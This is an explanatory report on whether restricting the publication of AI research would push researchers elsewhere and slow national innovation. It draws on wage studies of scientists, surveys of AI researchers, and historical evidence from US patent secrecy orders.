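# Would restricting the publication of AI research drive researchers elsewhere and slow national innovation?

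## The claim and the evidence that could test it

A publication restriction is any rule, order or policy that stops, delays or screens the public release of research findings, methods or code. For example, a government might require researchers to get official approval before publishing a paper on artificial intelligence (AI). Critics predict that researchers will leave for places that let them publish, and that the country will fall behind in the technology it wanted to protect.

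*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether researchers should withhold or delay some AI findings for security reasons, and suggested assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern such as digital security. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the government, was considering a rule that would let it be the first to see significant code-breaking results obtained with AI, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not.

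### From a rule to a slower country

The prediction about departures holds only if four conditions are met. Researchers must value publishing. The restriction must make a post noticeably less attractive. Researchers must then act on their dislike by changing employer, country or field, or by never joining. Finally, the country must lose work it would otherwise have had, which may not happen if equally able people fill the empty posts.

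There is good reason to think that researchers value publishing. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that they prefer employers who let them publish and speak at technical conferences, partly because this builds their reputation among peers and future employers. The motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who gain most from showing what they can do. An employer who wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason to be open. Interviews in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) fit this account. People in the field understood that companies let staff publish to attract other researchers, and many took Apple's silence as a sign that its machine learning programme had not got very far.

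At least one employer privately reasoned the same way. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in a 2016 email that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", as VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* reported. The email also counts against the claim, because Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI and evidently thought the company could withstand the change.

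Researchers may value publication without being willing to resign over it. Review would burden them little if the office answered within a week and refused one paper in a thousand, but heavily if it took a year and gave no reasons. Vague rules probably restrict more than their text requires. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* points out that university administrators who do not know whether a rule covers a project tend to take the most cautious course, while the researchers remain free to work elsewhere. Its author used to handle research security in the White House science office.

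Some researchers would stay but evade the restrictions. In a report on publication norms, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned of a "black market" in which authors spread rejected work by other routes, out of reach of mainstream criticism. It also expected scientists to move towards topics that would pass the new standards, since their careers depend on publishing. Still, the institute thought the danger of underground research was highly unlikely to be big enough to rule out stricter standards.

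### Losses that need nobody to move

Restricting publication can slow a country's innovation even if every researcher stays. Other researchers cannot build on a result until they know it, and a laboratory may spend a year on a problem that another in the same city has already solved. Bostrom lists this duplication among the disadvantages of secrecy.

Code matters here as well as findings. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which examined 11 years of papers from five leading AI conferences, argues that shared code makes it easier to build on existing work, but that authors who share it may lose some of their head start on the next paper. Sharing can therefore benefit the country even when it puts the author at a disadvantage. In security research, the people who need a result include those who must repair the flaw. For this reason, Castro (2026) argued in *The Government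 Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting research into encryption weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

The Federation of American Scientists gives an older example from the physicist Richard Feynman's recollections of the Manhattan Project. Staff separating uranium-235 at Oak Ridge could not solve their production problems because the nuclear physics they needed was held at Los Alamos. Production recovered after Feynman and others persuaded the government to share it. Because the secrecy was between two parts of one project, the anecdote shows how the harm arises but provides little evidence of its size across a whole economy.

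JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, estimated that if a university research programme costing $1 million to $3 million a year had to control access to its work, security might roughly double its cost. The estimate covers guarded buildings and compliance staff, so it applies much better to classified or otherwise controlled work than to a simple approval rule. Startups and smaller universities would struggle most with such costs, because many cannot afford to vet all their employees.

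Theory does not settle whether openness speeds research up overall. Bostrom noted that a general rule forcing companies to be more open could reduce their spending on research, because they would earn less from ideas that anyone could copy, but he left the net effect undecided. This argument supports letting companies keep secrets, which they are already allowed to do, but lends little support to forbidding companies to publish when they want to.

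*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of competing laboratories, that publication can slow research by removing the reason to race. If every domestic laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier and none could pull ahead. Each would then weigh the danger to the whole industry when deciding how hard to push its research. In a version with three laboratories, removing only the contest leaves the research share at 0.33 per cent, while full publication can lower it to 0.06 per cent. The result depends on complete and immediate publication, because any work that laboratories keep private gives them a reason to speed up again.

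### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction point out that rivals read papers too. If a result stays unpublished, a hostile government or a criminal group must discover it independently, steal it or do without it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) compared AI with computer security, where researchers often defend disclosing flaws because it lets others fix them, and concluded that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI. It did not examine the broader effects of scientific openness, but called most of them beneficial.

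They can also doubt that papers weigh much in a researcher's choice of job, since pay and computing power may matter more. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a small number of companies and elite institutions control access to the most capable models and the hardware behind them. Participation in the top AI conferences closely follows access to that hardware. A researcher who leaves such a company to publish may be unable to continue the same work, but this evidence doesn't show how many would leave anyway.

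Whether a restriction drives researchers away depends partly on where else they could go. If one company forbids publication, its staff can join a competitor, unless all the competitors do the same. For example, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request by December 2026, according to Geo News's sources, so moving between them would not have helped a researcher who wanted to continue that work. Similarly, researchers could not avoid a restriction by moving between countries that had all adopted it, but they could avoid one country's rule by moving abroad.

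The weakest part of this case is the assumption that secrecy holds. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points to a 2023 breach that exposed details of OpenAI's internal work, and to the constant movement of staff between institutions and countries. Researchers who leave take with them at least the unpublished work they remember. If restrictions drive researchers out, as critics predict, they therefore also undermine the benefit that supporters hope for.

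### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions vary greatly in severity, and we can infer little about a severe one from evidence about a mild one. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Restriction | What it does | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary withholding | Authors keep a finding, method or code to themselves | The authors or their laboratory |
| Company embargo | A finished paper waits for a fixed period | An employer, usually through the employment contract |
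| Prepublication review | A reviewer reads the work first and may demand changes or refuse release | An employer, a funder, or a government agency to which the author has a legal duty |
| Export control | The holder of listed technology needs a licence to transfer it to foreigners | A government; in the United States, mainly the Commerce Department |
| Secrecy order | An inventor may not disclose an invention described in a patent application | A government; in the United States, the patent office, on the advice of defence agencies |
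| Classification | Only people with a security clearance may see the information | Officials with legal authority to classify; in the United States, the president authorises them |

Restricting publication can also restrict who may work on the research. US export rules generally exclude fundamental research, a policy with roots in the Cold War. To qualify, the results must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share, and the researchers must not have accepted limits on sharing them for commercial or national security reasons. A laboratory that agrees to a government veto over its papers may therefore lose the exclusion. If its work involves technology on the control list, explaining it to a foreign colleague in the United States can then count as a "deemed export" and require a licence. Classification is more restrictive. One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers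 from outside the United States faced the prospect of a classification that would bar them from their own work.

Classification is also hard to apply to AI research. A Reagan-era directive makes it the US government's means of controlling federally funded fundamental research when national security requires control. But an article from the Federation of American Scientists says that the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, two of the main funders, have no officials who can classify new information as secret, and that referrals to agencies that can are very rare. Export controls and secrecy orders both reach private work, so the article overstates the problem when it says that the government cannot currently restrict information that arises outside federally supported research. Still, the limits on the government's control of such information matter for AI, because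 private companies do most of the leading research with private money.

### Employer, country and field

"Driving researchers elsewhere" can mean several things, with very different effects on a country. When a researcher moves from one American company to another, the first company loses, but the United States may lose nothing and may even gain if the new employer publishes. When the same researcher moves to Toronto or Paris, the United States loses the work but can still use whatever the researcher publishes there. A researcher who drops a restricted topic for an open one stays in every national headcount, so the loss shows up only as fewer papers on the old topic. The hardest researchers to count are those who would have come to the country but never do.

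In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Paul Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, predicted most of these outcomes. Grubbs wrote that in the medium term some American cryptographers may move to European universities, others will join AI companies and work in growing secrecy, and some of the best foreign students will study elsewhere. Only the moves to Europe would show up in emigration figures. However, Grubbs was writing about limits on the use of AI models for cryptography, which take away a tool but leave the right to publish formally intact.

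Low emigration does not prove that researchers are content. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* summarises a Bloomberg report that China now requires people working on strategically important AI projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before they travel abroad. Such a rule reduces departures whatever staff think of their jobs. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* identifies no publicly reported high-profile move from a Western AI company to a Chinese one. If American researchers did leave over publication restrictions, they therefore seem more likely to join a competitor at home or a laboratory in an allied country than a Chinese company.

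### Slower than whom?

A country that restricts publication can slow its own research and still extend its lead if its rivals slow down more. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule reduces the country's yearly progress by a tenth, and reduces the progress of a rival that used to learn from its papers by a fifth. If the rival can rediscover the hidden results within weeks, however, it loses almost nothing, and the rule mainly slows the country that imposed it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting only domestic papers or patents.

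The size of the lead matters for the same reason. According to the Federation of American Scientists' article, a protective policy makes sense for a country safely ahead of competitors that need decades to catch up, but the United States can no longer assume it is in that position. The lead in AI may be very small. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

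### Testimony about people and evidence about papers

Much of the testimony in this debate concerns policies other than restricting publication. Remco Zwetsloot, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned that all the United States would achieve was to "drive scientists out of the U.S.", in remarks that CSET reproduced from the news outlet Axios. Zwetsloot was discussing proposals to close areas of research to foreign students or to limit who could come to study, and the fear was that researchers would choose Canada or another country instead. People barred from a country cannot choose to stay, whereas researchers whose papers are delayed can keep their jobs, and it is uncertain how aggrieved they would be. Zwetsloot also found that more than 90 per cent of Chinese students who earned AI-related doctorates in the United States stayed for at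 least five years, so the country was still retaining most of these researchers and had a great deal to lose if that changed.

Other contributions have the same limitation. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argued in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that US laboratories could keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vetted staff according to risk, which again concerns who may work there. The Federation of American Scientists' article lists recent departures from the United States and attributes them to green card denials, funding problems and layoffs. Its most striking example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States detained and deported in the 1950s and who went on to build China's missile programme. His case shows the danger of expelling scientists, but he did not leave because of restrictions on publication.

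Opinion surveys address the subject more directly, but they do not measure behaviour. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine learning researchers whether research institutions should practise prepublication review, but a person who dislikes review may still take a job that requires it. Stronger evidence would come from a natural experiment, in which a restriction applies to some researchers or fields but not to similar ones, so that a comparison can separate its effect from those of changes in pay, funding or visas. Job offers can also provide evidence, because a researcher who turns down a higher salary in order to keep publishing shows how much pay they will give up for that freedom.

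## How much pay scientists give up in order to publish

The economist Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, used competing job offers to estimate how much researchers value the freedom to publish. Economists call such a sum a compensating differential, the extra pay that makes up for an unattractive feature of a job, such as danger or a ban on publishing. The larger it is, the more an employer that bans publishing must pay to keep its staff, and the more reason critics of publication restrictions have to expect researchers to leave.

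### Several offers to the same biologist

Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were finishing their first temporary research post at a leading university or medical centre and looking for long-term work. The main sample was small, with 66 people who each had at least two offers and 164 offers in all, according to *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Williams, 2015). For each offer, Stern recorded the starting salary and how much academic freedom the job allowed, asking whether researchers could publish their discoveries, how strongly the employer encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their existing projects.

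Comparing salaries across different people would be misleading, because employers that encourage publishing may also attract better researchers, who can earn more anywhere. Suppose a strong candidate could earn $100,000 at a company that allows publishing and $120,000 at one that forbids it, while a weaker candidate could earn $75,000 and $90,000. Each would give up a sixth of the higher salary to publish. But an economist who saw only the strong candidate's $100,000 offer and the weaker candidate's $90,000 offer would conclude that companies that allow publishing pay more. Comparing two offers to the same person avoids this mistake, because the person's ability doesn't change between them.

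Stern's result reversed when the comparison was limited to offers made to the same person. Before this correction, science-oriented employers appeared to pay slightly more, although the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. After it, they paid less. With further controls, the estimate was -0.19 on a logarithmic scale, which means they paid 17 per cent less than other employers. Williams describes this as a discount of about 20 per cent. The pattern was similar when Stern left out academic jobs, so low university salaries do not explain it.

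The method assumes that all the offers were equally serious. Stern tested this by comparing the offers that candidates accepted with those they rejected, and found them similar. The method also assumes that science-oriented employers did not differ in unrecorded ways that affected pay, which is harder to check. As Williams notes, jobs that offered one academic freedom tended to offer others, so part of the discount may reflect the chance to continue a favourite project.

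On the other hand, the discount may understate how much researchers care. In Stern's model, a science-oriented company pays:

wage = ability × (base rate + researcher's share of the productivity gain − value the researcher puts on science)

Companies that are not science-oriented pay researchers only a base rate multiplied by their ability. At a science-oriented company, research may be more productive, and staff can bargain for a share of the gain, which raises their pay. But they are also willing to accept less in return for scientific freedom, which lowers it. The discount in the data is the net result of these two effects, so the value that researchers put on science could be well above 17 per cent. A company that banned publishing might therefore have to compensate its staff, and might also lose some productivity.

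### Who would accept a ban for nothing

Stern's average conceals large differences between researchers. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary at which they would take industrial research jobs that differed only in their opportunities to publish. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden.

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to enter the job market about this trade-off. The median candidate wanted 18 per cent more pay to take a job without publishing, as Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015) reported. This is close to Stern's figure, although Stern used real job offers and Sauermann and Roach used hypothetical ones. However,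 24 per cent of the candidates wanted nothing extra, and among those most likely to look for industrial research jobs, more than a third would have given up publishing without extra pay. Some candidates would not have given it up for almost any salary.

People who want to work in companies therefore seem to mind secrecy less than other scientists. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, had already found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science", economists' term for the wish to take part in a scientific community and win its recognition. These students cared more about salary and access to resources. A company could hire people who do not mind secrecy, and might then pay little or no premium for it.

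Scientists who would give up publishing for little extra pay may be less able. In *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, a 2011 working paper based on a survey of 1,400 life scientists, Sauermann and Roach found that abler scientists expected higher pay than others even when they could publish, and also wanted more extra pay to give up publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach concluded that companies are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

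The draft paper *Not All That Glitters is Gold* (Boudou, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that a secretive company would lose its most useful staff. Boudou used records of people who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 1970 and 2013 to estimate how productive each would be in a university and in a company, with pay as the main measure of productivity. The correlation between the two estimates was only 0.28. People with high potential in industry also needed a smaller pay premium to work there. A company that banned publishing might therefore lose the candidates with the best academic records and still hire many who would do well in its work.

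Boudou found that people likely to excel in both academia and industry tended to put intellectual challenge and independence first, while those likely to excel only in industry placed more weight on salary, responsibility and promotion. This is less reassuring for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They do a good deal of research that resembles academic work, so they probably compete for the people who excel in both.

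Questionnaire answers seem to have some value as evidence, though they may not predict what people do when they get a real job offer. Roach and Sauermann followed more than 2,300 doctoral students into their first jobs and found that ability and career preferences strongly predicted who joined a startup instead of a larger company, according to the Illinois News Bureau. This finding may not apply to limits on publication, because choosing a small employer is different from rejecting a secretive one.

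### What AI researchers say they want

The job offers Stern studied were made to biologists more than 20 years ago, so AI researchers may give up quite a different amount of pay in order to publish. Surveys of AI researchers cover their opinions and plans but don't measure how much pay they would give up.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 who had papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 59 per cent supported prepublication review by research institutions, though only 20 per cent agreed strongly. The question described review as a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, which is much milder than a government veto.

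Opinions also depended on what authors would have to withhold. While 84 per cent said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 per cent said they must always share the trained model. A rule against releasing trained models would probably upset far fewer researchers than a rule against describing methods. Researchers in universities and companies did not differ significantly on these questions.

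Who does the reviewing may matter just as much. Respondents who worked in the United States gave the US military an average trust rating of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public. Many who accepted review by their own institution might therefore object to review by a defence agency. In the same survey, 31 per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. This suggests that some AI researchers would leave a job on principle, but a delayed paper is a much smaller grievance than an employer's work on weapons. Only 17 per cent of the researchers contacted responded, all before the recent growth of the frontier labs.

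In *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues used the same survey to study why AI researchers move between countries. Professional opportunities and environment mattered to 91 per cent of respondents. Most also named lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relationships, and almost half named ease of immigration or immigration incentives. Professional environment could include freedom to publish, but also pay, colleagues and computing power, so the answers don't show how much freedom to publish matters by itself.

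The United States had a large advantage in attracting researchers at the time. Among respondents living elsewhere, 58 per cent thought they had more than a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years, compared with 35 per cent for the United Kingdom and 28 per cent for Canada. A mild publication rule would probably not have erased this advantage, but it would have added to existing visa problems. Of respondents living in the United States, 69 per cent said that visa and immigration difficulties seriously impeded good AI research there.

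Zwetsloot and colleagues also describe two surveys by Aiken and co-authors of people who had studied for AI doctorates at leading American universities. The job factors that students most often rated as extremely important included growth opportunities, colleagues, research interests, technical challenges and location. Of the graduates who left the United States, 58 per cent said job opportunities abroad were highly relevant to their decision, 57 per cent said the same of family and friends, and 33 per cent said the same of the immigration system. A publication restriction could make jobs abroad more attractive by comparison, but would have little effect on family ties.

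### From universities into companies

According to Boudou, the share of new computer science PhDs in the United States who joined companies rose from 33 per cent in 2003 to 70 per cent in 2023. Preference may be part of the reason, alongside the commonly cited shortage of university posts. Roach and Sauermann (2024), in the preliminary draft *Academia or Industry?*, point to recent evidence that many people with science doctorates prefer industrial research.

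These moves are weak evidence that AI researchers would give up publishing for money, because many of them could earn company pay and still publish. Wu (2023), in *Reveal or Conceal?*, matched the career histories of more than 40,000 people with computer science PhDs to their conference papers and patent applications. The share of conference papers with an author from industry rose over the decade before the study. About 24 per cent of industry papers had a matching patent application, compared with 5 per cent in academia, so companies often published an invention and protected it at the same time. The limits on publishing that Google DeepMind later imposed, and the staff losses there, are a more direct test.

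Wu also found that publishing helps researchers change jobs. Among employees outside six top technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, those with a new paper and no matching patent application were 27 per cent more likely to change employer within a year than similar colleagues with no new paper. They were also 51 per cent more likely to move to one of the six companies. This supports the idea that researchers publish partly to advertise their ability. Restricting publication could therefore reduce departures by making good researchers harder for other employers to find.

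Patent applications offer a way to test this, because they normally stay secret for 18 months. Authors whose papers had a matching application tended to be better researchers than authors with only a paper, but at first they changed employer less often. Over three years, as the applications became public, these authors became 13 per cent more likely to change employer and 35 per cent more likely to join a top company. Their employers had apparently been able to keep them for longer because the applications were secret.

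A publication restriction could reduce a country's innovation even if fewer researchers changed jobs. In Wu's economic model, revealing the patent applications at the same time as the papers would raise the total innovation of these computer scientists by about 5 per cent, mainly because the most able would reach the most productive companies sooner and new employers would assign them better work. That estimate covers only a delay in revealing patent applications, while the papers themselves remained public. A ban on papers would hide much more, so the loss could be larger.

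### The cost to a university and to a frontier lab

Suppose a university pays an AI researcher $150,000 a year and a frontier lab offers salary and shares worth $1 million. Both amounts are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The table gives the extra yearly pay that each employer would need to offer if it banned publishing.

| Basis for the estimate | University | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
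| Stern's estimate for biologists, 21 per cent | $31,000 | $209,000 |
| Median PhD candidate in Sauermann and Roach's survey, 18 per cent | $27,000 | $180,000 |
| Candidate who puts no value on publishing | $0 | $0 |

The university would struggle more than the lab to compensate its researchers for a publication ban, even though it would need less money. Based on Stern's estimate, a department of 30 researchers would need about $940,000 more a year, enough to employ six more people at the original salary. Unless the government that imposed the ban covered the cost, the department would probably have to shrink or accept weaker candidates. A frontier lab with 500 researchers would need about $105 million more a year, but a company already paying them $500 million might well be able to afford it.

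The lab might not have to pay the premium. A university researcher who wanted 21 per cent more to give up publishing would accept a job that barred it for about $181,000, and the lab offers more than five times that. The premium matters mainly when the researcher has a similar offer from another lab that allows publishing. If a national rule restricted publication at every domestic lab, none could make that offer, and the researcher would have to look abroad or accept a much lower university salary.

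Boudou estimates that some scientists would need a much higher premium to leave academia. About 40 per cent would need an extra 3.8 times their academic wage to be indifferent between a university and a company. In this example, that means $570,000 on top of $150,000, or $720,000 in total, which is still below the lab's offer. The premium covers everything they would miss about university life, so publishing accounts for only part of it.

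Applying a percentage from biologists' salaries to a million-dollar package is questionable. In Stern's model, scientific freedom is worth a sum of money that rises with a researcher's ability but does not depend on salary. If the researcher in the example wanted the same $31,000 from either employer, the lab would need to raise its offer by only 3 per cent. Neither calculation applies to researchers who would not give up publishing for almost any sum, and a rich lab could lose them as easily as a poor university could.

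Extra pay for secrecy would be hardest to justify in early, exploratory research. Williams explains a 2008 model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, which starts from Stern's result. In their example, a drug is worth $10 billion, but only if all ten stages of research succeed. If each stage had an even chance of success, the project would be worth about $10 million before the first stage and $5 billion before the last. Paying ten researchers an extra $209,000 each would use up about a fifth of the project's value at the start and a negligible share at the end. The economists were writing about the freedom to choose projects, but the same arithmetic applies to publishing.

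## Secret patents in the Second World War and lost journals in the First

Even if no researchers leave, a country that restricts publication can lose the work that others would have built on the hidden results. Economists have measured such losses from the secrecy that the United States imposed on inventors between 1940 and 1945 and from the collapse of scientific exchange between enemy countries after 1914.

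### How the patent office kept inventions secret

In July 1940, soon after the fall of France, Congress authorised the US patent office to keep an invention secret if its disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used government archives to reconstruct how the programme worked. If an examiner thought an application related to national defence, he or she sent it to reviewers from the armed forces and three civilian agencies. If any reviewer recommended secrecy, the office stopped examining the application and forbade the applicant to disclose the invention. Anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and the loss of the patent. Applicants could not appeal, though they could offer the invention to the government and seek payment later.

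By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, covering roughly 1 in 25 applications. The share was far higher in the fields that mattered most to the war. Among applications that eventually became patents, orders covered 71 per cent in cryptography and 61 per cent in radar in each field's peak year. Officials met in late August 1945 and agreed to lift all orders on 30 November, except those that the reviewing agencies asked to keep. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy. Some officials at the meeting feared that a peacetime version of the programme would drive invention underground and slow technical progress.

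### Why the mass release makes a natural experiment

A simple comparison of secret and public patents would be misleading, because the reviewers chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same year and technology class, which might make it seem that secrecy helps an invention succeed.

The mass release avoids this problem. An inventor who applied in 1940 could lose five years, while one who applied in the spring of 1945 lost only a few months for an equally sensitive invention. On average, secrecy delayed patents by two and a half years for applications from 1940, but caused no measurable delay for those from 1945. Gross could therefore compare inventions that had all received an order but had stayed secret for different lengths of time. The comparison would fail if the reviewers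 had become choosier as the war went on, but Gross found little sign of this in their correspondence or in the patents.

The study combines nearly 2.5 million patents from 1920 to 1979 with archival lists of secrecy orders. The lists identify 8,475 secret applications, about three-quarters of the total, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. They also identify 13,131 patents that reviewers considered and cleared. If a pattern appears among the secret patents but not the cleared ones, secrecy is a more likely cause than the inventions' military interest. Gross left out Manhattan Project patents, which the government exempted from the mass release.

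### Firms that left the field

Gross compared how firms responded to heavy and light secrecy, using only firms that had received at least one secrecy order. For each firm and technology area, Gross calculated the share of wartime patent applications that became secret, then checked whether the firm patented anything in that area in each five-year period before and after the war. In the late 1930s, the heavily affected firms were no less likely than the others to patent in a given area. After the war they were much less likely to, and the difference lasted until at least 1960.

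The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in a firm's chance of patenting in an area if all of its wartime applications, rather than none, were under secrecy.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No contract with the main wartime research agency | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Contract with that agency | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
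| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Few firms went from one extreme to the other. In a more realistic comparison, a firm with half of its applications under secrecy would have been about 12 percentage points less likely to patent in that area in the early 1950s than a firm with a tenth under secrecy. Some firms stopped patenting altogether, especially those that had worked in only one area before the war.

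Firms hit hard by secrecy therefore moved to other fields. Patent records can't show for certain whether they stopped inventing in the old field or only stopped applying for patents there. Gross thinks they probably changed their research, because small firms reacted most, whereas large firms should have reacted most if firms had just switched from patents to trade secrets. Firms may have stayed away after 1945 because rebuilding skills and equipment was expensive, or because Congress extended secrecy orders into peacetime a few years later.

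The programme did most harm to small firms outside the government's research effort. Government contractors, by contrast, had a customer for their secret inventions and could ask permission to share them with trusted suppliers.

Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched five catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, dating from 1938 to 1955–56, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 or 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference, which suggests a delay of a few years. The evidence comes from one company, and customers may have bought similar products that no secrecy order covered.

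### Counting inventions that never happened

Nobody can directly count the inventions that secrecy prevented, so economists measure follow-on research (later work by others that builds on a published result) by counting the later patents that cite an earlier one. In the 1940s patent examiners chose most of these citations, so a citation shows that someone produced a closely related invention, but not that they had read the earlier patent.

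Consider patents whose owners had no contract with the wartime research agency. About 86 per cent of them received at least one citation by 1979. Among applications from the second half of 1940, secret patents were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive a citation than patents in the same class that the reviewers had cleared. Among applications from the first half of 1945, the secret patents were 6.4 points more likely to receive one, as we might expect of better inventions that had lost little time. The effect of long secrecy is the difference between these two gaps:

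6.4 − (−6.5) = 12.9 percentage points

12.9 ÷ 86 = 15 per cent

Patents kept secret only briefly were about 15 per cent more likely to lead to at least one later patent than those kept secret for years. The cleared patents showed no such change between 1940 and 1945. The effect came from citations by other firms, not from firms citing their own earlier work. This fits the explanation that outsiders lacked information, since a secrecy order does not stop inventors from building on their own ideas.

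Contractors' patents, however, showed no measurable effect from secrecy, and when Gross analysed all patents together, the difference between long and short secrecy was too small to distinguish from chance. The patent office printed no citations before 1947, so the records miss some early follow-on work. Gross therefore traced new technical words through later patent titles and found a similar pattern, although fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new words came from secret patents.

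Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original application. The gap then faded, so inventors seem to have caught up with the hidden work once they could see it. Gross could not establish how much the programme slowed American invention overall. The most heavily restricted fields grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the total loss may have been limited, but Gross had no similar unrestricted fields to compare them with.

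### Did secrecy work?

The government wanted to keep useful technology from its enemies, and Gross found evidence that secrecy helped. If the secrecy orders had failed, the new ideas in secret patents should have appeared in public documents during the war. To test this, Gross took words that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945 and measured how often they appeared each year in the full text of patents that were not secret. One example is "radar", which first appeared in the title of an application from March 1942.

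Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in these texts than words from public patents. Use of the secret patents' words jumped in 1945 and stayed higher until at least 1955. Since the secret inventions were more important on average, people would probably have discussed them more during the war too if they had known about them.

Google's collection of scanned books showed the same result. Gross found 1,089 of the new words there, and those from secret patents became more common only after the war. Words from applications that the reviewers had considered and cleared showed no such increase, which makes it less likely that a general post-war interest in military technology explains the change.

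The finding weakens the argument that technical secrets always leak. The patent office kept thousands of inventions out of print for up to five years, although many of them belonged to private firms with no government contract. But wartime classification and other security measures also helped keep them secret, and Gross could not separate the effects of these measures from those of the patent office's orders. Public texts also can't show what foreign spies learned or what enemy engineers invented for themselves. Reviewers could lift an order early if they decided the enemy already had comparable technology, but they rarely did before 1945 because they tended to be cautious.

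### Secrecy orders since 1951

Congress continued the policy in peacetime through the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of an interested government agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). Orders now last for one year, but agencies can renew them indefinitely, and inventors can appeal. The office has used the Act against cryptographers as well as weapons makers. Still, orders are rare in peacetime. Between 2005 and 2015 the office issued 1,171 of them on 5.8 million applications, or about 1 in 5,000.

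At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office had issued 356 new orders in the previous 12 months, almost half of them at the Navy's request, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020. By February 2026 the total had reached 6,543, according to the patent attorney Steve Hansen's *Your patent sucks* (2026). Few new orders apply to private inventors. Hansen counted 18 in fiscal 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government does not publish its current criteria, so outsiders can't tell how widely the policy applies.

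De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied secrecy orders on patent applications from 1982 to 2000. Because inventors cannot cite a patent they cannot see, the study looked at the older patents that secret patents had cited. Suppose that one older patent on antennas had led to a secret improvement, while a similar one had led to a public improvement. If disclosure helps inventors, the line of work with the public improvement should attract more new patents. The study matched older patents by technology, year, location and the number of citations they had received before the secrecy order.

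The main comparison covered secrecy orders that lasted more than three years. During the secrecy period, the 505 older patents that the secret inventions built on received on average 1.35 fewer citations than the 1,244 in the comparison group, a fall of about 41 per cent relative to the mean of 3.31. A statistical method better suited to counts put the fall at 29 per cent. The gap continued to widen in the five years after the secret patents were published, so publication did not quickly restore the lost work.

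De Rassenfosse and colleagues also checked whether something other than secrecy could explain the result. Secrecy orders that lasted less than a year had no measurable effect, as expected, because patents at that time normally stayed unpublished for about two years anyway. Firms without defence contracts also cited the affected patents less, so the fall in citations doesn't just reflect defence companies hiding their own inventions. The fall was clear only among inventors more than 500 kilometres away, perhaps because people nearby had learned about the technology in other ways.

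This study provides stronger evidence than Gross's that secrecy does more harm than disclosure, because Gross compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. But this study covers a small group of older patents that had already proved useful, so we can't apply the 41 per cent to all research in a restricted field, let alone to a whole country.

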